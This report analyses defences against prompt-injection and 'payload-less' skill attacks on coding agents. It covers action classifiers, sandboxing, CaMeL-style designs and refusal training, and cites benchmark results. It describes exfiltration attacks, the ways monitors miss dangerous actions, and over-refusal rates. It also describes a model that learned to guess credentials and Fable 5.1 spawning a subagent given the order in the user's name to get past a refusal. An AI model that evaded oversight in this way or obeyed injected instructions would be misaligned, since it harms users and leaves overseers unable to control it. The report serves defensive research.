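A classifier can also read each new piece of text as the agent fetches it, including linked pages like the one AIR changed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe on the company's servers that scans files, web pages and command output for attempts to hijack the agent. When the probe finds one, the text still reaches the agent, but with an added warning to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for.

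Such probes are less useful for skills, which are expected to contain instructions. Etteib and colleagues tried Attention Tracker, an existing detector of injected instructions, on skills they had reviewed. It scored 0.564 at ranking malicious skills above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A classifier trained on hostile text can also perform badly on actions. *Parallax* (2026) reports that a system with an injection classifier active for every type of action blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions in a test. The classifier caused 14 of those blocks, including blocks on ordinary file writes and emails that it labelled as injections with full confidence.

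### Having a second model approve each action

Coding agents traditionally ask the user before running a risky command, but Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, whereas Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. By 12 November 2026, the automatic check was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

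In this mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without a check. A classifier model examines most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tools' output so that neither persuasion by the agent nor hostile text in the output can influence the classifier's decision. A quick first pass clears most actions, and a slower pass reasons about the rest. By default, the classifier treats only the current code repository as trusted, and its rules forbid sending data to a service the user never specified.

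Anthropic gives an example close to a payload-less attack. An agent reads a file with an instruction to post the project's secrets to a web address "for validation", then tries to do so. The classifier never receives the file, but it doesn't need it, because nothing the user said accounts for the transfer. The same reasoning would apply to the setup skill, where the developer asked for a running project and the agent proposed a command that sends passwords to an outside server.

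A payload-less attack loses some of its advantage over ordinary malware when a classifier checks the agent's tool calls. The agent has to write the harmful code, so the code appears in those calls before it runs, whereas a finished script bundled with a skill may never appear there. If the agent writes a script and runs it later, the classifier is instructed to judge the script's contents as well as the command that starts it.

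In Anthropic's initial tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

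OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on confinement. It works inside a sandbox that limits where it can write and blocks network access by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reviews actions only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. In the paper's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.

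Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives tool outputs and can run read-only checks on the machine. This gives it more context but also exposes it to hostile text. On artificial test cases, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions in which injected text led the agent to run remote code, steal secrets or upload files. It doesn't review anything the sandbox already allows, so by default it would review an attempt to send the diagnostic settings to a server but not the deletion of files in the project folder.

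Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products, with 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when Anthropic's models ran without the classifier, so it had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review made a clearer difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, reducing the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

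An independent test produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests often left unclear what the agent was allowed to act on. When an agent exceeded its authorization, the permission checker approved the action in 54% of cases for Claude Code (13 of 24), 93% for Codex and 80% for Qwen Code. The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted actions.

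The rates don't apply to payload-less attacks, because nobody was attacking these agents and the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, but the reason for the errors does apply. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. Yang and colleagues then added a statement specifying whose objects the agent could change, and in which project and environment. When the checkers judged the same actions again, the share of forbidden actions they approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer permitted actions. Stronger models did not consistently help. A classifier faces the same problem with the support server if nobody has told it who owns the server.

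### What the model's provider can see

A company that runs a model for its customers receives the full prompt, including the text of any skill the agent has loaded, and its model generates each command before the agent framework runs it. The company can run classifiers on this traffic to look for misuse. Anthropic's safety pipeline flags sessions for review. In a study of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, limited to accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, a model rated the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The second rating helps show whether the user misused the agent or the agent overstepped.

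A provider can also compare sessions across customers, which a check on one machine can't do. A single transfer to an unfamiliar support server might be legitimate, but an innocent explanation would be much less likely if the same paragraph appeared in a thousand customers' prompts, each time followed by a command that sent credentials to the same address. Comparing many requests might also expose malware such as HONESTCUE, whose prompt looked harmless on its own.

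The provider also may not know which servers a customer owns, can't see what a bundled script does on the customer's machine, and receives nothing from models that people host themselves. Closing the account, a common response to misuse, would be the wrong remedy for a payload-less attack because the account belongs to the victim. The provider would have to block the command or warn the user instead. Anthropic doesn't report how often its pipeline flags harm that began with a skill.

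### Innocent words in a harmful context

The main objection to intent classification is that the text may contain no sign of harmful intent, as with the instruction to send diagnostic settings. Checking the agent's actions partly answers this objection. A proposed command specifies what the agent would read and where it would send the data, so a classifier can compare both with the user's request.

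But a command can be ambiguous too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears old build files and recompiles a project. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can delete temporary files in one folder and all the source code in another.

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. It saves the state of the agent's isolated workspace, cuts off the network and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and where it tries to connect. A model compares this record with the user's request. Caper then either keeps the result or restores the saved state and gives the agent a reason.

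Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damages files, each paired with a harmless twin that has the same request and command. Without the record of effects, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the record, it blocked 1% of the twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Under Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but they ran it with other companies' models, so that rate may not apply when it runs with Claude.

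These tasks hid the harm in existing tools, whereas a payload-less skill has the agent write the code where the checker can see it. A record of effects could still help with the setup skill, because a command that sends every environment variable looks the same whether or not the machine stores passwords in them, and only the effects differ. Caper could miss a tool that detects the sandbox or delays its harmful actions until after the trial run.

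Harm can also build up over several steps that each look acceptable, as when Claude carried out a planner's list of steps for tasks it had previously refused. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that judges each proposed action together with its context. Of the 268 cases the classifier missed, 17.5% involved risk spread across several steps. Of its 307 false positives, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools.

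Designers also have to decide whether the classifier should receive the skill's text. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps and the proposed action, but not the skill's text. The text therefore can't directly bias its decision, but the guard also can't identify a backup step as part of a presentation skill the user chose, and it may block the step as unexplained.

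These checks slow the agent down and sometimes stop legitimate work. Caper's approving model took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and the sandbox added about half a second to each approved command. Together, these delays would add roughly twelve minutes to a session with 200 approved commands. Even at Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors were independent.

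A wrong block does less harm if the agent can continue. When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. The guard that doesn't read the skill ends the task at the first block.

Small specialised classifiers can wrongly block far more harmless actions when those actions are written as shell commands, the form in which coding agents often act. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote actions from existing tests as shell commands without changing what the actions did. On one benchmark, the false-positive rates of four of the five specialised classifiers rose by 21 to 47 percentage points, while the error rates of the leading general models changed by at most 3.4 points. Converting the commands back to the original format before the check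 removed the effect, but only for the kinds of rewriting that the converter was built to reverse.

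## The view that the agent's powers should be restricted

Classifiers, scanners and people all let some harmful actions through, so supporters of restriction assume that some text will eventually mislead the agent. They arrange its working environment so that the harmful act fails whatever code the agent writes. If the agent can't read passwords, or can't connect to the attacker's server, the setup skill can't steal passwords, however innocent its passage about diagnostic settings sounds.

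Restricting the agent's powers applies least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should have only the access its job requires. It suits defence against payload-less attacks because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. A limit on which network addresses the agent can reach, for example, works the same way on code a model has just written as on older code written by a person.

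The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker who can get such an agent to read their text can make it collect the private data and send it out. Willison argues that people who mix tools from different sources can stay safe only by avoiding this combination.

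Willison also distrusts products that promise to detect most attacks, because an attacker will look for attacks they miss. Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". The argument is particularly strong for skills, since an attacker can publish one text that many people install. If a detector fails on 1% of 10,000 machines, the attacker has 100 victims.

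In an August 2026 post collected in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison accepts that Anthropic's auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action. But auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and Willison would still rather run agents without the data or tools that could cause harm.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule, under which an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection. The properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers damage such as deleted files. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or some other reliable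 check.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that a spam message tries to turn against its user. The developer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, deny it access to the real mailbox, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent's powers can also change partway through a session. It might begin with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose its connection before it opens internal systems.

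### Asking the user before each action

The weakest restriction lets the agent keep all its powers but requires a person's consent to use them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes Claude Code's earlier default, in which the agent asked for permission before every file change and shell command. In theory, this could stop a payload-less attack, because the user can inspect the agent's code before it runs.

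Users approve almost everything, and they become less careful as the prompts repeat. The testers in Anthropic's study blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Many users also stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created standing permissions for shell commands, many of which covered everything run through a language such as Python. Since an agent can write almost any program in Python, such a permission is close to unlimited. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

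Users pay more attention to larger questions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, a far higher share than for individual permission requests. This suggests that approval works best when requests are rare, so another mechanism has to handle routine cases.

### Limiting files and network addresses

With confinement, the operating system enforces the limits, so text that persuades the agent doesn't change them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex does this. On a developer's own machine, the agent's commands can normally write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and they have no network access. Some folders inside the project, including one that holds Codex's settings, stay read-only, which makes it harder for an instruction file to get the agent to loosen its own restrictions.

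Under these defaults, an agent following the setup skill might collect the passwords, but it couldn't send them from a shell command without approval. Codex must have had network access in Liu and colleagues' payload-less study, so the study's leak rates don't apply to Codex with network access turned off.

However, setting up a project usually means downloading other people's packages. If a developer turns on Codex's network access for this, commands can reach any address unless the developer also turns on a setting that limits them to a list. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's stricter internal policy, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Under that policy, the user would be asked to approve a connection to the setup skill's support server, and may consider that request more carefully than one of many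 requests to run routine commands.

Other products enforce less by default. OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that users have to turn this on. OpenClaw's documentation warns that the container is not a perfect security boundary.

| Agent | Default restriction | What users can change |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine | Commands have no network access and can write only to the workspace | Open network access, or a list of permitted addresses |
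| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | The agent works offline, without the secrets used during setup | Full internet access, or a list of permitted addresses |
| Claude Code | A classifier checks most actions other than reading and editing project files | Manual approval, or no permission checks |
| OpenClaw | Tool calls run on the host machine | A separate container for each session |

ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode, which limits the outgoing requests that could carry stolen data. It isn't designed to keep hostile instructions out of what the model reads. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, says it is meant for people at higher risk because it reduces what the product can do. Willison approves of the design but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

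### Keeping secrets away from the agent

An agent can't leak a password that it can't obtain. In Codex's cloud version, a setup stage can use the network and configured secrets to install what the project needs, and Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts. For local use, OpenAI lets users block the agent from reading particular files while still letting it write to the rest of the workspace.

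This is harder when the agent needs a secret to do its work, such as a database password without which the project may not start. The developer can then limit what a thief could do with the secret. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts, with strict spending limits. A password to a test database would be of little use to a thief because the customers in it are invented.

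*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends credentials that expire quickly. If the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack had lasted only an hour, they would not still have worked the next day, but an automated attack could have used them within that hour.

### Enforcing the permissions that a tool declares

Phones restrict apps more selectively. An app declares what it needs, and the operating system blocks the rest. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to MCP servers, which are programs that give agents tools, such as file access or web search, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. These servers often run with all of the user's permissions.

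In AgentBound, each server has a manifest that lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the server starts, the user turns these into specific permissions, for instance to read one folder or contact one web address. The server then runs in a container that holds only the permitted folders and environment variables, and a firewall blocks any address the user has not permitted.

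Bühler and colleagues demonstrated this with a server they wrote to steal a private login key. Without restrictions, the server sent the key out. When they blocked its network access, it could read the key but not send it, and with full restrictions it couldn't read the key.

In further tests on malicious servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped attacks that used undeclared files or addresses, but it missed attacks that stayed within the granted permissions. In one missed attack, a poisoned tool description redirected a cryptocurrency payment through a service that the agent was allowed to use. The restrictions caused little delay, adding less than a millisecond per operation and up to about 400 milliseconds when a server started.

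Bühler and colleagues had language models draft the manifests for 296 popular servers. They report that 80.9% were correct, but this figure appears to rest on the verdicts of only 21 maintainers, 17 of whom accepted the manifest. Nearly three quarters of the 96 projects they contacted never replied. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and these matched the models' drafts on 96.5% of the individual capabilities, which is stronger evidence that the drafts are accurate.

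The drafts also show why general capabilities give little protection on their own. Outgoing network access appeared in 83.1% of them and permission to read environment variables in 79.6%, so more than 62% must have included both. Those two capabilities are enough for the setup skill's theft. The specific permissions would prevent it. One maintainer pointed out that a server should receive only the variables it uses, and a tool that receives only a version number can't read the password stored beside it.

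In its present form, AgentBound would not stop the setup skill, because it restricts MCP servers and the skill has the agent write commands for its own shell. A framework could apply the same kind of limits to the shell, but the user would then have to decide which variables the agent needs to set up a project, probably before knowing much about the project.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

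The restrictions described so far limit what the agent can do after it has chosen an action, but other designs limit which text can influence the choice. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six of these designs. All follow the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once the agent has read it. In the simplest design, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. In another, it commits to a plan before it reads anything untrusted.

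CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, takes this further by having the model write its plan as a program. Willison explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts an address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
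2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and labels its contents as untrusted.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email and looks for Bob's address. It has no tools, and it can return only something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same untrusted label, because the address came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. If the address is on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

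Suppose an attacker wrote the email and included an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The program has no step for forwarding anything, and the only model that reads the instruction has no tools, so nothing happens.

The attacker might instead get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The program would then run as planned but send the message to the wrong person. Willison's earlier Dual LLM design separated the two models in the same way, and the CaMeL paper identified this weakness in it. CaMeL's labels counter the weakness by letting the interpreter check where the address came from.

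These checks depend on good policies, which users have to write and maintain. If the policies are too strict, users get constant approval requests and may start to approve everything. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### What restrictions cost in completed work

Researchers usually measure protection and usefulness with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while some of the data they read contains hostile instructions. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%.

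The same paper reports that Progent, which checks each tool call against a written policy, reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Task completion fell from 79.4% to 76.3% when there was no attack. During attacks, it rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because agents that were not diverted could finish more of the user's task.

*SecureClaw* (June 2026) introduces another system that restricts agents and tests it alongside CaMeL and Progent on 629 attacks and 97 harmless tasks. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the harmless tasks (30%), compared with the 77% reported elsewhere. SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59, though some attacks got past Progent. The test used adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent, which may account for part of the gap between CaMeL's two results.

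Other designs fall between these results. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested enforcement outside the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that it reduced task completion in interactive use by 8.6 percentage points. A developer might accept that loss for a project with access to customer data but not for a weekend experiment.

AgentDojo has become less informative about security as models have improved. *APPA* (2026) left it out of its evaluation because leading models already resist its standard attacks without any defence. With such a model, AgentDojo can reveal a restriction's drawbacks but not its benefits. The restriction may still help against newly written attacks, which may succeed where the benchmark's old ones fail. There is little evidence about such attacks on policy-based systems. *guardscope* (2026) found only one published test of this kind in which the attacks took account of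 the defence. The system tested, Progent, remained effective, but the test used a single attack template.

### Theft through a permitted channel

An agent without access to files or a network can do very little programming, so every practical restriction leaves some channels open, and an attacker can try to send data out through one of them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email and can leak secrets in a plausible message. The Nx malware put stolen data on GitHub, a site that many coding agents need to reach. A rule that allows connections to GitHub doesn't distinguish between the user's private repository and a public one.

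Anthropic has closed a less obvious gap in Claude's tool for reading web pages. To keep the tool from leaking private data through made-up web addresses, Anthropic had limited it to addresses the user had typed or a companion search tool had returned. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul used this exception in an attack disclosed in July 2026. Paul built a site where the agent's choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer, even though every request complied with the rules. The tool can no longer follow links from fetched pages.

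Salesforce's agent could load images from a list of trusted sites, but the registration of one listed domain had expired. Security researchers registered the domain and showed that they could use it to receive data about sales leads. Salesforce corrected the list and blocked the agent from generating links to untrusted sites.

Both companies could fix the errors in their lists, but *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found that permissions for individual tool calls can't detect sensitive content that an agent sends as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination. For example, if the setup skill's support server runs on a cloud platform that the developer's own projects use, a rule that approves the whole platform would let the passwords through. Stricter permissions can also block legitimate variations of a task.

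Tracking data can help the system treat a password differently from a version number, even when both are going to the same place. CaMeL can track data because its interpreter runs every step of a simplified program. But a coding agent also runs compilers, package managers and scripts, and CaMeL's interpreter can't follow a password inside those programs. A cautious system could treat everything produced by a program that has received a password as secret, but this would block a lot of harmless work. It could also track data at the operating-system level, as SkillDetonate does when testing skills, though the tracking would have to work during ordinary use on a developer's machine.

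### When the user chose the untrusted text

An installed skill is a harder problem for these designs than a hostile web page. An agent can summarise a web page without letting the page determine any of its actions, but a skill is only useful if it can influence what the agent does.

In CaMeL, the designer would have to decide which model reads the skill. If the privileged model reads it, the skill helps shape the plan, and sending the diagnostic settings can become one of the approved steps. If only the quarantined model reads it, the skill can't add steps. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* describes the same difficulty with email. If a user asks CaMeL to perform all the actions requested in a message, the privileged model can't make a plan because the message is untrusted.

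Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that most of their designs don't stop hostile instructions in the user's own prompt, including text that the user has copied from an attacker's website. A skill that the user installs is much like that copied text. Their safest design for a coding agent does block most outside instructions. A quarantined model converts documentation into a strictly formatted description of the functions it covers, which could, for example, limit each function name to 30 characters. This would remove most hostile prose, but it would also remove the advice and examples that make a skill worth installing.

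How the Rule of Two applies depends on whether the user or framework counts the skill as untrustworthy input. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems. To stay within the rule, it filters everything it reads by author. The filter might accept a colleague's skill but should reject a stranger's skill from a public marketplace. But a user who deliberately installed the stranger's skill may consider it trusted, and then the agent would have all three properties without the supervision Meta requires.

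Restrictions on data can still work when a skill influences the plan. Even if the setup skill's author effectively chose every step, a policy could allow passwords to go only to listed servers. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, a system that enforces rules about where information may go but does not separate the planning model from the one that reads untrusted text. On AgentDojo, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked all but one attack. The benchmark counted that attack as successful because the agent quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel, although it booked the hotel the user wanted.

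AgentDojo has no installed skills, so this result doesn't show how well TACIT would handle them. But the approach would at least give the user an easier question to answer, which is whether a database password should go to an unfamiliar server rather than whether an agent should send diagnostic settings. The user would only see this question if someone had marked the password as secret, so the system would miss a password that a developer had left unmarked in an ordinary configuration file.

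### Removing hacking material from the model's training

A model's developer can also try to limit what the model can write. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. The model has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Moonshot can't recall those copies or control how people use them, which gave it a good reason to act before the release.

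Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The older Kimi K3 solved only 33.3%, so the new model is still much better at hacking.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that develops a model's skills after it has learned from a large body of text. The cuts could therefore affect only the training that Moonshot added to K3. That training also improved the model's general programming ability. Its score on one of Moonshot's long coding tests rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Some of this improvement may have carried over to exploiting software flaws.

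The cuts are unlikely to stop the theft code in a payload-less attack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes them as reducing the model's ability to write working exploits, which take advantage of flaws in software. The setup skill doesn't need an exploit, because the agent already has permission to read the settings, and sending them to a server takes a few lines of ordinary code. A model that couldn't write those lines would also struggle to write code for error reporting, backups and most web applications.

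Removing this material could also make a victim's agent less likely to refuse. The model in the refusal that Liu and colleagues reproduced from the payload-less study declined because it recognised the requested steps as a classic attack. A model that has learned less about attacks might recognise fewer of them. Moonshot's exploit test measures how well the model can attack software, so it doesn't show whether the cuts made refusals less likely.

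## The view that the model should be trained to refuse

Moonshot tried to make its model less able to write attacks. Other developers rely more on training a model to recognise attacks and refuse to help with them. This approach is attractive against payload-less attacks because the victim's model has to write the harmful code, so the attack fails if the model refuses.

The model is also the only possible check while that code is being written. A marketplace scanner reads the skill weeks earlier, and a classifier or monitoring program examines the command after it is finished. To write working code, the model has to specify which values the code will read and where it will send them, so it has to turn a vague phrase like "diagnostic settings" into a list of variables. At that point, the model has enough information to detect that the list includes passwords.

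Training also applies wherever the model runs. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop without a firewall or a list of approved servers still gets whatever caution the developer trained into the model. In the Nx attack, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests on machines whose owners had probably never considered such an attack.

A model that is present during an attack may still fail to detect it, though. Ding and colleagues found that when Claude models refused a harmful task, they almost always did so at the first step, but a skill's harmful instruction may only come up well into the work.

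### How developers train a refusal

Training starts from a model that has only learned to continue text. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

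where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of two points means that people would prefer that answer about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the original model towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

If people rate a short refusal above working malware, training on their ratings makes the model produce more such refusals. But people also give low ratings to an assistant that won't fix a login page because the request mentions passwords, so the same training discourages refusals too. The model learns a tendency from examples, and that tendency may not extend to a request that resembles none of them.

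Developers can add examples from real misuse to a model's training data. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google DeepMind used what it learned from state-backed hackers' activity to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini itself, so that the model could refuse similar requests.

Training for agent work can also undo some of this caution. Agents practise on simulated computers, where completing a task earns a reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests, describes practice environments that accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials. The model then showed related behaviour in environments outside that training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs, but the episode shows how a model that has learned to respect passwords in one exercise can learn to guess them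 in another.

Developers train a model to rank instructions by source because human feedback on whole answers doesn't directly teach it whose instructions to follow. They write examples in which instructions conflict, such as when the developer's standing instructions forbid something the user requests, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked source. They also include examples without a conflict and reward the model for following both sources. Without these, it might learn to ignore users whenever standing instructions are present.

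Training on injected instructions extends this to text that should have no authority. The developer plants an instruction in a web page, file or command output, gives the model an ordinary task that involves reading it, and rewards the model for finishing the task as if the planted instruction weren't there. The examples also need to include harmless guidance that the agent should use, such as the build steps in a project's documentation, because a model that ignored every instruction in a file would be safe from injection but of little use to a programmer.

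### Refusing harm and ignoring strangers

When a user asks for malware, the model should refuse because the request is harmful, even though the user is entitled to give the agent instructions. An instruction on a web page to end the agent's summary with a soup recipe is harmless, but the model should ignore it because text on a web page has no authority over the agent.

Refusing harmful requests and ignoring instructions from strangers are separate skills. A model that refuses every request for malware might still follow a web page's instruction to add a recipe. Another might ignore all instructions in web pages but write whatever its user requests. Many real injections come from a stranger and also ask for something plainly harmful, so either skill could lead the model to stop.

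The setup skill's passage about diagnostic settings sounds routine, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests may find nothing to refuse. The user also installed the skill, so a model trained to rank sources has some reason to obey it. Lowering the rank of all skills would give the model more reason to doubt this one, but it would also make the model less likely to follow the legitimate skills the user chose.

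Training might be better aimed at how the model fills in the details. The model could learn to leave out anything that looks like a credential unless the user has asked for it, and to check before sending data to an address the user never mentioned. Neither habit requires the model to judge the author's intentions. Anthropic reported something similar in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, which tended to raise concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models, for instance by asking what a requested item was for before starting work on it.

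Ranking also relies on labels that the model usually can't check. Agents increasingly start other agents, called subagents, to do part of a job. While monitoring its employees' use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that a subagent had refused to do a code review because the order came from another agent, whose message didn't count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and gave it the order in the user's name.

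Anthropic saw Fable 5.1 circumvent restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and the model did so to finish what the user wanted. Still, the first subagent had ranked its sources correctly, and the new one received a prompt that misidentified the prompt's author.

### How often recent Claude models refuse

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested the model in Claude Code with 61 malicious requests, such as requests to create malware or software for monitoring people without their consent. It also used 61 sensitive requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. It ran each request ten times, without the extra safeguards that customers get.

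| Model | Permitted requests helped with | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

Wrongful refusals are uncommon on this test. Mythos 5.1 failed to help in about 10 of its 610 permitted runs and went along with the request in about 59 of its 610 malicious runs. The gap of nearly seven percentage points between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 equals roughly four of the 61 malicious requests, so I would not rely much on the models' ranking.

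According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, the model helped with permitted security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more often. Refusing more malicious requests doesn't have to mean helping with fewer permitted ones, since Mythos 5 refused as many as Sonnet 5 and helped with more permitted requests.

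Extra safeguards can interfere with a model's refusals. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as involving hacking, it can pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with these fallbacks scored slightly worse on its alignment tests than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic adds that the older models may be less able to give an attacker real help.

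All of these requests came from the user, and the malicious ones broke Anthropic's rules. They are a fair test of whether someone can get Claude Code to write malware by asking for it, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle an instruction to report diagnostic settings, which an honest colleague might also have written.

### Injected instructions on the first attempt

The evidence on ignoring strangers' instructions is more favourable. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built a benchmark with model developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. It selected 1,804 injections that people had written in public competitions and that worked well across different models. The benchmark's 37 scenarios cover coding, other tool use and control of a desktop, and the attacks try to cause irreversible harm such as data theft, data deletion or unintended payments.

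Anthropic reports that a single attack attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, 0.4% against Opus 5 and 0.6% against Fable 5. For coding alone, it gives Fable 5.1's rate only for 15 attempts. That rate is 0.3%, so the rate for one attempt can't be higher.

About half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8, so the coding result is for a product that uses both models. The fallback made little difference across the whole benchmark. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered, and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered.

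Models from other companies did considerably worse. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the most resistant of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 1.0% against Fable 5.1. Against most of the others, the success rate was between 24% and 53%. A developer can evidently train a model to resist this kind of attack much better than many models do. However, these were existing attacks, and attackers who keep revising their attacks against the test scenarios succeed much more often.

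Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test that Anthropic reports for it, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Its results illustrate why resisting injections and refusing malicious requests need separate scores.

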